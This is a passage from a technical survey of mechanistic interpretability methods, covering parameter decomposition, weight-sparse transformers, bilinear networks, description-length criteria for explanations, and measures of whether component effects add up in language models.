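A subcomponent can span several attention heads, so describing a network head by head can describe one mechanism several times. In layer 1 of the model, one head attends mostly to the previous token, and several others partly do so. The query and key matrices are both sums of subcomponents, so a head's attention score is a sum of contributions from pairs of subcomponents, one from each matrix. A single pair produces much of the attention to recent tokens in all of these heads, and removing its contribution removes that attention.

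Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model continues "< u , v" with ">", which it predicts with probability 0.547. Attention in layer 1 carries information about the opening bracket to the position of "v". This helps produce a query in layer 2 that matches opening brackets, so the two layers work partly in series, like the heads behind induction. When they ablated the output of attention in layer 2 at that position, the model still favoured closing brackets, but no longer the right kind. The probability of ">" fell to 0.02, while that of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279.

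Their graph for this prediction has 158 subcomponents. They also found 14 subcomponents that predict ">" correctly when all the others are off, but fail completely when an adversary can turn the others partly on. This means the 14 can produce the answer by themselves, but the model's own computation involves many more.

Neither graph is a full explanation, because neither is enough to compute the model's output. The weights are a sum of the parts, but the MLP layers apply a nonlinear function after adding up the parts' contributions. For example, if one subcomponent sends −1 to a ReLU neuron and another sends 3, the neuron outputs 2, but separately they would produce 0 and 3, which add up to 3. This model uses a smoother function, which has the same problem. Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study these combinations.

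### Decomposing only what a task uses

Decomposing a large model completely would take a great deal of computation, so Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and leave the rest in one large remainder. For the style-sheet language CSS, this took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of these alone behaves much like the original on CSS but fails on other languages.

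They also applied the method to a transformer with 12 layers and 85 million weights, not counting token embeddings, but only for two prompts. The model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey picked two pairs of subcomponents in layer 9, each with one specific to "numpy" and one to "pandas", and swapped the directions they write. The edited model completes "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly change. This is better evidence for the decomposition than a good reconstruction score, because the decomposition was never trained to survive such a swap. However, short memorised phrases are easy to edit, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect edits to a model's knowledge of the world to be harder.

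### Training a transformer with few connections

Parameter decomposition has to find separable parts in a network that wasn't trained to have them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has just a few connections.

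A circuit in such a model is a set of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight, so the weights directly show which nodes are connected. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that achieved a loss of 0.15 with every other node fixed at its average activation.

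These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same loss on general code. Deleting only a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

One of the circuits closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps:

1. At the opening quotation mark, the first MLP layer computes two numbers. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
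2. Much later, in layer 10, an attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value. The last token always sends the same positive query, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies the number for its type. A positive number leads to a double quotation mark and a negative one to a single mark.

Each part has a short description, and these descriptions and the wiring are enough to derive the answer. A list of the features "quotation mark" and "double or single" would not show that the first determines which token an attention head attends to and the second determines what it copies.

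A second circuit decides whether a list should end with "]" or "]]". One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head outputs "nested list" if the average is above a threshold. Because the signal is averaged, long lists should cause errors. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1. Two in 10 tokens average 0.2 and one in 10 tokens averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates nested from flat lists. But two in 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the circuit will treat the nested list as flat.

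Gao and colleagues found that the full model does make this mistake on long lists. It also makes the opposite mistake, closing a flat list with "]]" when an earlier comment contains unmatched open brackets. Long lists also cause the first mistake in dense models of similar ability, which may therefore use a similar mechanism. Predicting these mistakes required knowing both the averaging step and the threshold that follows it.

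Not every circuit separates so neatly from the rest of the model. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, and the task uses 9 of them. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283, and some nodes that the description leaves out add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from 2026, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one by one, far more than in dense models.

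### The price of sparsity

For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way.

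The method could still help explain existing dense models. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. In a sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to resemble that for a single one, then translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. These experiments suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but don't show that they have the same circuits.

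### Removing the activation function

Both approaches so far keep the nonlinear functions that make it hard to combine parts on paper. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, replaced them with multiplication. Their layers are bilinear, which means that they multiply the input by two matrices and then multiply the two results entry by entry:

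h = (Ax) ⊙ (Bx)

If one row of A is (1, 2) and the same row of B is (3, −1), the output is

(x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂²

The layer can therefore learn nonlinear functions. Each output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs, so we can read from the weights how every pair interacts.

The weights of a bilinear layer form an array with three indices, one for the output and two for the pair of inputs:

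h_l = Σ_{j,k} T_{ljk} x_j x_k

A tensor is an array with any number of indices. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) defines a contraction as a sum over an index that two tensors share, as in matrix multiplication. A tensor network is a diagram of tensors connected by the indices that are summed over, much like the string diagrams of Tull and colleagues.

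A bilinear layer is linear in each of two copies of its input x if we treat the copies as separate inputs. It isn't linear in x itself, since doubling x doubles both copies and multiplies the output by four. Dooms and colleagues therefore draw the copying as a separate step. A network with three bilinear layers unfolds into a tree with eight copies of the input at the bottom, which pass through four copies of the first layer, two of the second and one of the third. Everything in the tree is linear except the copying. They call such a network a χ-net.

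An L-layer network of this kind computes a polynomial of degree up to 2^L. Adding a constant 1 to the input allows lower-degree terms, since 1 × x₁ is x₁.

We can contract the tree in any order. Joining two neighbouring layers gives their exact combined effect, without running the network on any data. That is impossible in general with ReLU layers, because their combined effect changes with the input.

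### Finding the directions that matter to the whole network

Dooms and colleagues use this structure to find which directions between layers matter for the final output. Their algorithm has three steps, called orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation.

Orthogonalisation removes arbitrary scaling from the weights. One layer could double a value and the next could halve the weight that multiplies it, which would change the numbers in both layers but not the function, so the size of a weight in a single layer can be misleading. Starting at the input, the algorithm rewrites each layer so that its output directions are at right angles to each other and have a standard length. It moves the leftover factor into the next layer, so the network still computes exactly the same function.

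Diagonalisation works in the opposite direction, from the output down. For the connection between two layers, the algorithm calculates a matrix G that measures how much each direction contributes to the tensor of the whole network. It calculates G from the matrix for the connection above and the layer in between, so each G reflects all the later layers of the network. The eigenvectors of G are the new components, and their eigenvalues rank them by importance.

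Truncation removes the least important directions. Section two's problem of small errors that grow in later components has a definite answer here, because the errors in the parts put a limit on the error in the whole. The unfolded tree of a three-layer network has 15 connections. If truncation removes no more than a share ε²/15 of the squared size of G at each one, the shortened network χ′ satisfies

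‖χ − χ′‖ ≤ ε‖χ‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of the network's tensor. For a total error of at most 10%, each connection may lose about 0.07%. The limit applies to the network's coefficients, and Dooms and colleagues leave a limit on its loss for future work.

### Reading house numbers

They tested the method on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs used for digit recognition. Their three-layer network reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for a similar ReLU network. For networks with one to four layers, the gap was between 1.5 and 2.2 percentage points. A purely linear model reached only 23%, so the multiplications are essential.

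After diagonalisation, Dooms and colleagues could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. Many of the remaining input directions look like edge detectors or rough digits. In the first two layers, about 90% of the weight norm belongs to products with the constant 1, so these layers mostly add up their inputs. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the main directions in the last layer back to the image, where these directions looked like typical examples of each digit.

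Even here, many small effects can outweigh the largest one. On one image of a 3 that resembles a 9, the feature with the largest positive effect favored 9. Many features with smaller effects counted against 9, and their combined effect left 3 slightly ahead.

### Each layer alone or the whole network at once

Dooms and colleagues compared their algorithm with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to find the main directions of a matrix, applied to each layer separately. They measured the effective dimension of each connection, roughly the number of directions that carry substantial weight:

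| Connection | Each layer alone (SVD) | Whole network in view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

For example, suppose one layer passes on x₁ and x₂ with equal weight, and the next layer uses only their sum. Examined alone, the first layer has two equally important directions, but in the whole network only the direction (1, 1) matters, because later layers never use the difference x₁ − x₂. Even a careful description of the first layer alone could not reveal this, because it depends on the next layer.

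The SVHN network has the same property on a larger scale. Each layer looks complicated by itself, but the network as a whole uses only a few combinations of what the layers can compute. This is the clearest evidence so far that how the parts connect can matter even for choosing the parts. Researchers usually divide each layer into parts first and then ask how the parts connect. Here, that approach would have produced dozens or hundreds of directions per connection, most of which matter little to the output.

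The numbers are very low partly because of the constant input. A value below 2 would mean that a connection uses only the constant dimension and that the network is fully linear there, and the first two connections come close to this. Without the constant, the effective dimension is about 14 for every connection, which is still 6 to 16 times smaller than the SVD values. However, Dooms and colleagues do not report SVD values without the constant, which a fair comparison would need.

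They suspect that the figure of 14 reflects the data, since telling ten digits apart may not require many dimensions. A language model has to distinguish far more, so its connections might remain high-dimensional even when the analysis takes the whole network into account. The comparison also comes from one small network designed to allow this analysis, so it doesn't show how large the difference would be in a ReLU network or a transformer. The algorithm would not apply directly to standard attention, because standard attention uses softmax, which is not a polynomial.

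The ranking also depends only on the weights, so it could place a direction too low if real images activate it strongly, or too high if they rarely activate it. Dooms and colleagues plan to include the data in the decomposition. Memory is another obstacle because the requirement grows with the cube of a layer's width, from about 17 million numbers at the width of 256 used here to about 69 billion at a width of 4,096.

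## Choosing between decompositions by description length

Parameter decomposition, weight-sparse training and the χ-net algorithm all look for simple parts but measure simplicity differently. Some measure is necessary because too many decompositions reproduce a network's behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted them for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly on their own. For each one, they counted the ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron consistently with its activations. There were 535.8 ways on average and more than 45,000 in total, and most of these explanations are incompatible with each other.

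Gauderis and colleagues propose one standard for choosing between decompositions: among the explanations that are faithful enough, prefer the one with the shortest description.

### Minimum description length

The standard comes from statistics. According to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), Rissanen introduced the principle of minimum description length (MDL) in 1978 as a way to choose between models of some data. The best model is the one that minimises

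L(model) + L(data | model)

The first term is the number of bits it takes to write down the model. The second is the number it takes to write down the data for someone who already has the model.

Suppose the data are 1,000 bits that alternate between 0 and 1, with three exceptions. Writing them out takes 1,000 bits. If the rule "alternate, with three exceptions" takes 100 bits and the position of each exception takes 10, the total is only 130 bits. A more complicated rule is worth its extra length only if it shortens the description of the data by at least as many bits.

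These lengths depend on the code, which assigns a string of bits to each item. No code can give every item a short description, because at most 2^k items can have descriptions of k bits or fewer (*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, 2026). The choice of code therefore determines which items count as simple.

### Description length for sparse autoencoders

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the principle to SAEs. They imagine sending a network's activation vectors to a friend who has the SAE's dictionary. For each vector, we send a list of the active features and how active each one is, and the friend rebuilds the vector approximately. If L₀ of the D features are active and each activation takes B bits, the message has a length of about

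L₀ (B + log₂ D)

since it takes log₂ D bits to pick out one feature from D. With a larger dictionary, fewer features can usually rebuild the vector equally well, but naming each of them takes more bits. The shortest message therefore tends to come from a dictionary of intermediate size.

For one SAE trained on GPT-2, with 25,000 features of which 65 are active, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one feature active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues put this at 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied B by log₂ D instead of adding them. Adding them, as their formula does, gives about 2,006 bits, still more than the SAE needs. As they note, the comparison somewhat favors the SAE, which captures only 93% of the variance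 while the other two are exact. But the formula doesn't count the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself, and a dictionary of every possible text would be too large to store.

They also trained SAEs of various sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those that had the same reconstruction error. The sparsest ones learned features that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while the densest learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that can occur in several digits.

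Description length can also disagree with sparsity about which features to use. Suppose two properties, A and B, are each present half of the time. An SAE could have one feature for A and one for B, or it could have three features, for "only A", "only B" and "both". If the code describes each feature separately, the lengths are as follows:

| How often A and B occur together | Features | Average number active | Description length |
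|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (independent) | A, B | 1.00 | 2.00 bits |
| 25% (independent) | only A, only B, both | 0.75 | 2.43 bits |
| 45% | A, B | 1.00 | 2.00 bits |
| 45% | only A, only B, both | 0.55 | 1.57 bits |

A preference for sparsity always leads to three features, even if A and B are unrelated. Under MDL, a separate feature for the combination is worthwhile only if A and B occur together often enough.

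Ayonrinde and colleagues also require what they call independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several active features should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Otherwise a person would have to keep track of far too many combinations. They still allow some hierarchy. For example, since all birds are animals, the message needs to include whether something is a bird only if the "animal" feature is active. This always takes fewer bits than having separate features for birds and other animals.

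Independent additivity makes sense for a single activation vector, which an SAE reconstructs as a sum. It doesn't extend to later layers, because they process that sum nonlinearly. The method therefore measures the description length of one layer's activations, but not of the computation that connects them to the rest of the network.

### The length of a compositional explanation

Gauderis and colleagues, who include Ayonrinde, apply MDL to the model as a whole. The function F that the model computes now takes the place of the data, and the explanation E takes the place of the model:

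L(F) = L(E) + L(F | E)

The first term is the complexity of the explanation. The second measures how unfaithful the explanation is by the number of bits needed to correct it. Statisticians usually minimise the sum, because their data are noisy and they don't know the true function. A network's weights, however, specify exactly what it computes, so Gauderis and colleagues limit the error and look for the simplest explanation within that limit.

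L(E) is hard to measure because it depends on what the reader already knows. They replace it with a sum of two quantities. The first is representation complexity,

L_rep = L(D) + Σ_c L(F_c)

where D is the wiring diagram and F_c is the function of component c. A component that occurs several times in the diagram counts only once in the sum, so reusing components makes the description shorter.

The second quantity is interpretation complexity, L_int, the length of a translation from the components' functions into human terms. It is low if the components correspond closely to concepts the reader already has. Gauderis and colleagues call L_rep + L_int the compositional description length, and they prove that it is an upper bound on the length of the explanation:

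L(E) ≤ L_rep + L_int

The proof works by describing one way to communicate E:

1. By the commuting condition, translating F into human terms gives E. Anyone who has F and the translation can therefore work out E, so L(E) ≤ L(F) + L_int.
2. Anyone who has the components' functions and the wiring can work out F, so L(F) ≤ L_rep.

Combining the two inequalities gives the bound. (Both steps ignore a small fixed cost for instructions on how to use the pieces. The first also assumes that the translation preserves composition, since L_int covers only the translation of single components.)

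The bound can be extremely loose. If a network with millions of weights only adds two numbers, E could be the phrase "adds two numbers", while L_rep may be millions of bits.

### Compressive refinement and the parsimony criterion

We can lower L_rep by redrawing the diagram. A syntactic refinement replaces components with diagrams of smaller components and leaves the model's function unchanged, or nearly so. It is compressive if L_rep doesn't increase. Splitting a component adds boxes and wires to the diagram, but L_rep can still fall if the new components are simple enough. At some point, further splitting adds more to L_rep through wiring than it removes by simplifying components.

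But a refinement that lowers L_rep may produce components that are harder to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues give the example of replacing components that line up with human concepts in a linear way by ones that don't. They therefore introduce the parsimony criterion. Going from model M to the refined model M′ is worthwhile if

L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′) − L_int(M)

The refinement must shorten the representation by at least as many bits as it adds to the interpretation. This restates the requirement that the total description length not increase. It is a useful reminder to count both lengths, but it doesn't provide a way to measure L_int.

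### A classifier for animals and colours

Gauderis and colleagues illustrate L_rep with a small linear classifier. It takes 64 numbers, in groups of 8, 24 and 32, and returns four scores, two for animals and two for colours. They count each weight as 8 bits and each box or wire in the diagram as 16 bits.

The simplest diagram has a single box, which computes all four scores from all 64 inputs. The second diagram has three boxes. Box f turns the first two groups of inputs into four numbers. The animal head computes its scores from these four numbers, and the colour head uses both these numbers and the third group. The third diagram removes the wire from f to the colour head, which then uses only the third group.

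| Diagram | Weights | Boxes and wires | L_rep |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 4 × 64 = 256 | 3 | 2,048 + 48 = 2,096 bits |
| Entangled | 4 × 32 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 36 = 208 | 10 | 1,664 + 160 = 1,824 bits |
| Disentangled | 4 × 32 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 32 = 200 | 9 | 1,600 + 144 = 1,744 bits |

The last step saves 80 bits: 64 for eight weights and 16 for one wire. The eight weights connect the four outputs of f to the two colour scores. Unless the outputs of f are redundant, deleting these weights preserves the function only if they are zero or too small to matter. The refinement therefore removes an unused connection from the diagram rather than separating two mechanisms that the network had mixed together, and somebody has to find out first that the connection is unused. Gauderis and colleagues do say that only the diagram was entangled, not the learned functions. The first step similarly requires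 that 64 weights in the single block were already zero, because the new diagram has no path from the third group to the animal scores.

The savings also depend on the code. A code with a short symbol for "all zeros" would have used very few bits for the eight weights. Gauderis and colleagues write that the specific code lengths matter less than the direction of the inequality, but the code lengths can reverse that direction. The first step removes 48 weights, which saves 384 bits, and adds seven boxes and wires. If each box or wire took 55 bits instead of 16, the single block would have a shorter description than the entangled diagram.

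The disentangled diagram isn't the shortest one either. Since the classifier is linear, we can multiply the matrices of f and the animal head to get a single 2 × 32 matrix. The model then has 128 weights and seven boxes and wires, for a total of 1,136 bits. A refinement can't make this change because it can split components but not merge them. Gauderis and colleagues mention the reverse operation, abstraction, in a footnote and allow researchers to combine it with refinement, but they don't use it in the example.

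### Five levels of refinement

Gauderis and colleagues also use refinement to compare existing methods, which they sort into five levels by how closely the new diagram has to follow the original.

| Level | Example | What the new diagram must preserve | What the method can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Post-hoc | Saliency maps | There is no new diagram | Differences between mechanisms that compute the same function |
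| 1. Architectural | Attention heads | The original diagram itself | Functional units that cross the architecture's boundaries or lie inside one of its parts |
| 2. Piecewise | Transcoders | The function of each original component, approximately | Patterns that span several components |
| 3. Global | Attribution graphs | Only the function of the whole model, approximately | Which original component does what, unless further assumptions hold |
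| 4. Intrinsic | Weight-sparse transformers | Nothing | How a given, already trained model works |

As researchers move from level 1 to level 3, they gain freedom to choose the parts but lose the connection to the model's original parts. For example, the cross-layer transcoder's graph for the "Copenhagen" prompt was shorter than the layer-by-layer graph but possibly less faithful to the model.

The table doesn't include parameter decomposition, which seems to fall between levels 2 and 3. Its subcomponents add up to the original weight matrices, as level 2 would require. But the few that count as important on a given token only have to reproduce the final output, as at level 3.

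### What a lower bound on length guarantees

Compressive refinement lowers an upper limit on the explanation's length, L(E), but doesn't necessarily shorten the explanation. If the refinement is exact and the translation into human terms stays the same, the explanation can't get shorter, because the commuting condition makes E the translation of F, and exact refinement leaves F unchanged. The 80 bits that Gauderis and colleagues save in the classifier therefore lower the limit without changing L(E).

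The same difficulty arose with the two small programs for 2x + 2, which ended up with a single explanation, and the same solution works here. If the explanation is the labelled diagram, then redrawing the diagram changes the explanation, and L_rep + L_int is still an upper bound on its length. The proposal makes more sense on this reading, although the theorem is about the other reading.

Even then, the shortest diagram may describe the wrong mechanism. "Add one, then double" has two boxes and three wires. "Double, add one, add one again" uses the same two functions but has one more box and one more wire, so it takes 32 more bits in the classifier's code. If a network runs the longer program, a search for the shortest diagram with the same overall function will return the shorter one instead. Methods at level 3 can make this mistake, but an exact refinement can't, because it has to preserve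 the function of every original component.

Gauderis and colleagues also guarantee that compression will not make the components harder to interpret, provided the code is comonotonic. A code is comonotonic if, whenever M′ has a representation no longer than that of M, its interpretation complexity is also no higher than that of M. With such a code, every compressive refinement meets the parsimony criterion.

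Finding a comonotonic code is difficult because checking that a code is comonotonic requires already knowing which models are easier to interpret, which is what the measure was supposed to help with. Gauderis and colleagues suggest codes that give short descriptions to models with sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical structure. This is sensible, but it assumes that such models are easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the code in their classifier example isn't comonotonic.

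Researchers don't agree on a measure of simplicity either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish the number of things an explanation refers to, the number of bits in its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it an open question which one is right for interpretability. Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, but their method instead keeps the description of the weights used on each input short, which they call a proxy. They write that no principled, general measure of a component's computational simplicity exists. L_rep has the same limitation, since it counts the bits in the components' functions and wiring rather than measuring how hard it is to follow what they do.

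Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can settle the choice. They ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node, and they report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. A finer measure such as description length would break some of the ties, but a difference of a few bits is a weak reason to believe one mechanism over another when a slightly different encoding could reverse it.

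### Explanatory optimism

Gauderis and colleagues address the worry that short descriptions may be hard to understand. They expect a model to exploit largely the same regularities that people use to understand the task. Compression removes redundancy and leaves these regularities, so the remaining parts should be understandable.

The reply relies on explanatory optimism, a conjecture from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). The strong form is that people, given enough time and good tools, can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence. The weak form, which Gauderis and colleagues use, is that they can understand most of it. The conjecture would fail if models relied heavily on "alien concepts", which nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the weak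 form necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, but they don't argue that it is true. They also leave open how to define the class of intelligences it covers.

Gauderis and colleagues don't assume the conjecture in any of their theorems. They say that if it is false for some model, we will find out because the model won't compress under a comonotonic code. But this test works only if the code tracks interpretability. With an ordinary code, a model could compress well into components that no one can understand.

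Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that an understandable explanation exists, which may not be the shortest one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that a zip file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original.

The experimental evidence is more encouraging. The shortest SAE description of handwritten digits used recognisable strokes, and the transformers that Gao and colleagues trained with few connections had circuits that people could explain. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found preliminary evidence for the converse, that understanding a model's mechanism allows shorter proofs about its accuracy. These results make compression a reasonable heuristic, but they come from small or specially trained models, and the proofs concern one-layer transformers on a toy task.

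### Compositional sparsity

A second worry is that splitting a network into simple components might require an enormous diagram. Gauderis and colleagues answer it with a theorem about compositional sparsity from Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. A function of d variables is compositionally sparse if one can build it from smaller functions that each depend on at most a small, fixed number of variables, and the number of these functions grows only polynomially with d.

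Every function that a computer can calculate efficiently has this property. The proof translates the calculation into a circuit of polynomially many logic gates, each with only a few inputs. Danhofer and colleagues combine this with an earlier result about how many parameters a network needs to approximate such a function of d variables with error ε. A network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε^(−d) parameters, while a deep network whose wiring follows the function's structure needs on the order of d ε^(−2). For ten variables and an error of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, that is 10 billion parameters versus 1,000.

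Gauderis and colleagues conclude that the diagram should grow only polynomially as they refine it. The theorem does show that a sparse diagram with this growth exists, but it could still have billions of boxes, each of which may be as uninformative as a single logic gate. A gate is easy to describe, but a list of a billion gates would explain a language model no better than a list of its weights.

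The theorem is also about the function, so a sparse diagram of it may have little to do with the steps a particular network takes to compute that function. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the diagram either. Danhofer and colleagues note that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every function of this kind from examples of its inputs and outputs. Researchers who have the network's weights have more information than those examples provide, so this result doesn't rule out an efficient search, but compositional sparsity doesn't guarantee one.

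### From the definition to a measurement

Gauderis and colleagues report no experiments on trained networks. They calculate description length only for the classifier, and there they calculate only L_rep. They argue that removing a wire between the two heads doesn't make the components harder to interpret, which is plausible in a model this small.

Gauderis and colleagues suggest starting with tensor networks, because both error and complexity might be efficient to measure in them. The χ-nets of Dooms and colleagues already come with a limit on the error from removing directions, and one can count the remaining weights directly. Standard description length counts only the bits in an explanation, not the work needed to derive the model's behaviour from them. Gauderis and colleagues want to replace it with a measure suited to readers with limited computing capacity, and name the one in *From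 Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) as a candidate.

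## Measuring whether the effects of parts add up

Besides comparing the description lengths of explanations, researchers can run a test on the trained network. They measure the effect of each component alone, then check whether these individual effects predict the effect of several components together. If they do, a list of components and their individual effects is enough to predict the result of removing any group of them.

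### Interactions between components

Let E(A) be the drop in some output score when researchers ablate component A, and E(A, B) the drop when they ablate A and B together. The interaction is the part that the single effects leave out:

interaction = E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B)

Suppose the score is 1 and the network needs both components to produce it. Ablating either one lowers the score by 1, and so does ablating both, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If either component is enough, ablating only one changes nothing and ablating both lowers the score by 1, so the interaction is +1.

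*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls these two arrangements AND and OR gates. Most methods for finding circuits start from the intact model and remove parts, so they easily miss one side of an OR gate. The opposite method starts from a run with disrupted activations and restores parts. It finds both sides of an OR gate but can miss part of an AND gate.

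The number of interactions grows much faster than the number of components. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that a joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus one interaction for every pair, every triple and every larger group. They studied a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". These heads form 325 pairs and about 67 million groups of all sizes.

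The interactions in this circuit are large. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 of the model's heads with their values from another prompt, the model's preference for the right name fell by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it more. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ablating eleven heads together had almost twice the effect predicted from ablating each one alone, because some of them are backups for others. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) describes heads in the same circuit that seem almost irrelevant alone but contribute substantially in pairs.

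The effect of even a single part depends on the state of the rest of the model. One can measure a head's effect by putting its value from another prompt into a normal run, or by putting its normal value into a run on the other prompt. For subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ by one word, the two methods give almost the same ranking of heads in GPT-2 small (correlation 0.996). In one version of the names task, where the prompts differ more, the correlation is 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

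Interactions disappear if the rest of the network responds linearly, and they tend to be small if the intervention changes little. They are also rare in some artificial test models. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 transformers compiled from short programs and found practically no interactions in 99 of them. A method that works on such models may therefore fail on trained ones.

### The SAE Additivity Residual

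Nobody can measure 67 million interactions one by one, but it is possible to estimate how much they matter in total. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, do this for SAE features. They choose one layer and one token position in a prompt and take the K most active features there. For a subset S of these features, they keep the contributions of the features in S and subtract the contributions of the others:

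h(S) = h₀ + Σ_{i∈S} a_i d_i

Here a_i is the activation of feature i and d_i is its direction. The term h₀ stays fixed and contains everything else in the activation vector, including the SAE's reconstruction error. The rest of the model runs on h(S) and produces a score g(S), such as the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers.

After doing this for many subsets, Ma and colleagues fit the best possible sum of single effects:

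ĝ(S) = θ₀ + Σ_{i∈S} θ_i

The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the share of the variance that this sum leaves unexplained:

SAR₁ = E[(g(S) − ĝ(S))²] / Var[g(S)]

A residual of 0 means the single effects predict the score for every subset, and a residual of 1 means they predict no better than the average score.

### AND and XOR

With two features, A and B, there are four subsets. Suppose that all four are equally likely. The behaviour either needs both features (AND) or needs exactly one of them (XOR):

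| Features kept | AND | Best sum for AND | XOR | Best sum for XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A and B | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

For AND, keeping A raises the average score from 0 to 1/2, and so does keeping B. The best sum therefore gives each feature an effect of 1/2. This sum is off by 1/4 in every case, so its mean squared error is 1/16. The variance of the scores is 3/16, so the residual is (1/16) / (3/16) = 1/3.

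For XOR, keeping A raises the score if B is absent and lowers it if B is present. On average, neither feature has any effect, so the best-fitting sum is 1/2 in every case. Its mean squared error is 1/4, the same as the variance, so the residual is 1.

An OR gate also has a residual of 1/3, so the residual doesn't identify the kind of gate. It also depends on how often each feature is present. If Ma and colleagues' procedure kept each feature with probability p, the residual would be (1 − p)/(1 + p) for AND and p/(2 − p) for OR. At p = 3/4, that is 1/7 for AND and 3/5 for OR, although the gates are unchanged.

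Adding a term for every pair of features to the fitted formula gives a second residual, SAR₂. With two features it is always 0, because the pair term lets the formula match all four scores. If a behaviour needs three features at once, single-feature terms leave 4/7 of the variance unexplained, and adding pair terms reduces this to 1/7, which is due to the three-way interaction. Ma and colleagues prove that, if the procedure keeps or removes each feature independently, the residual at any order equals the share of variance due to higher-order interactions.

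### Sixteen features at a time

Ma and colleagues measured the residual in three models, each at a layer about two thirds to three quarters of the way through. They used the 16 most active features for each prompt. These have 65,536 subsets, of which Ma and colleagues sampled 384, using 256 to fit the formula and 128 to test it. The table gives the median residual over 1,000 prompts:

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
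|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
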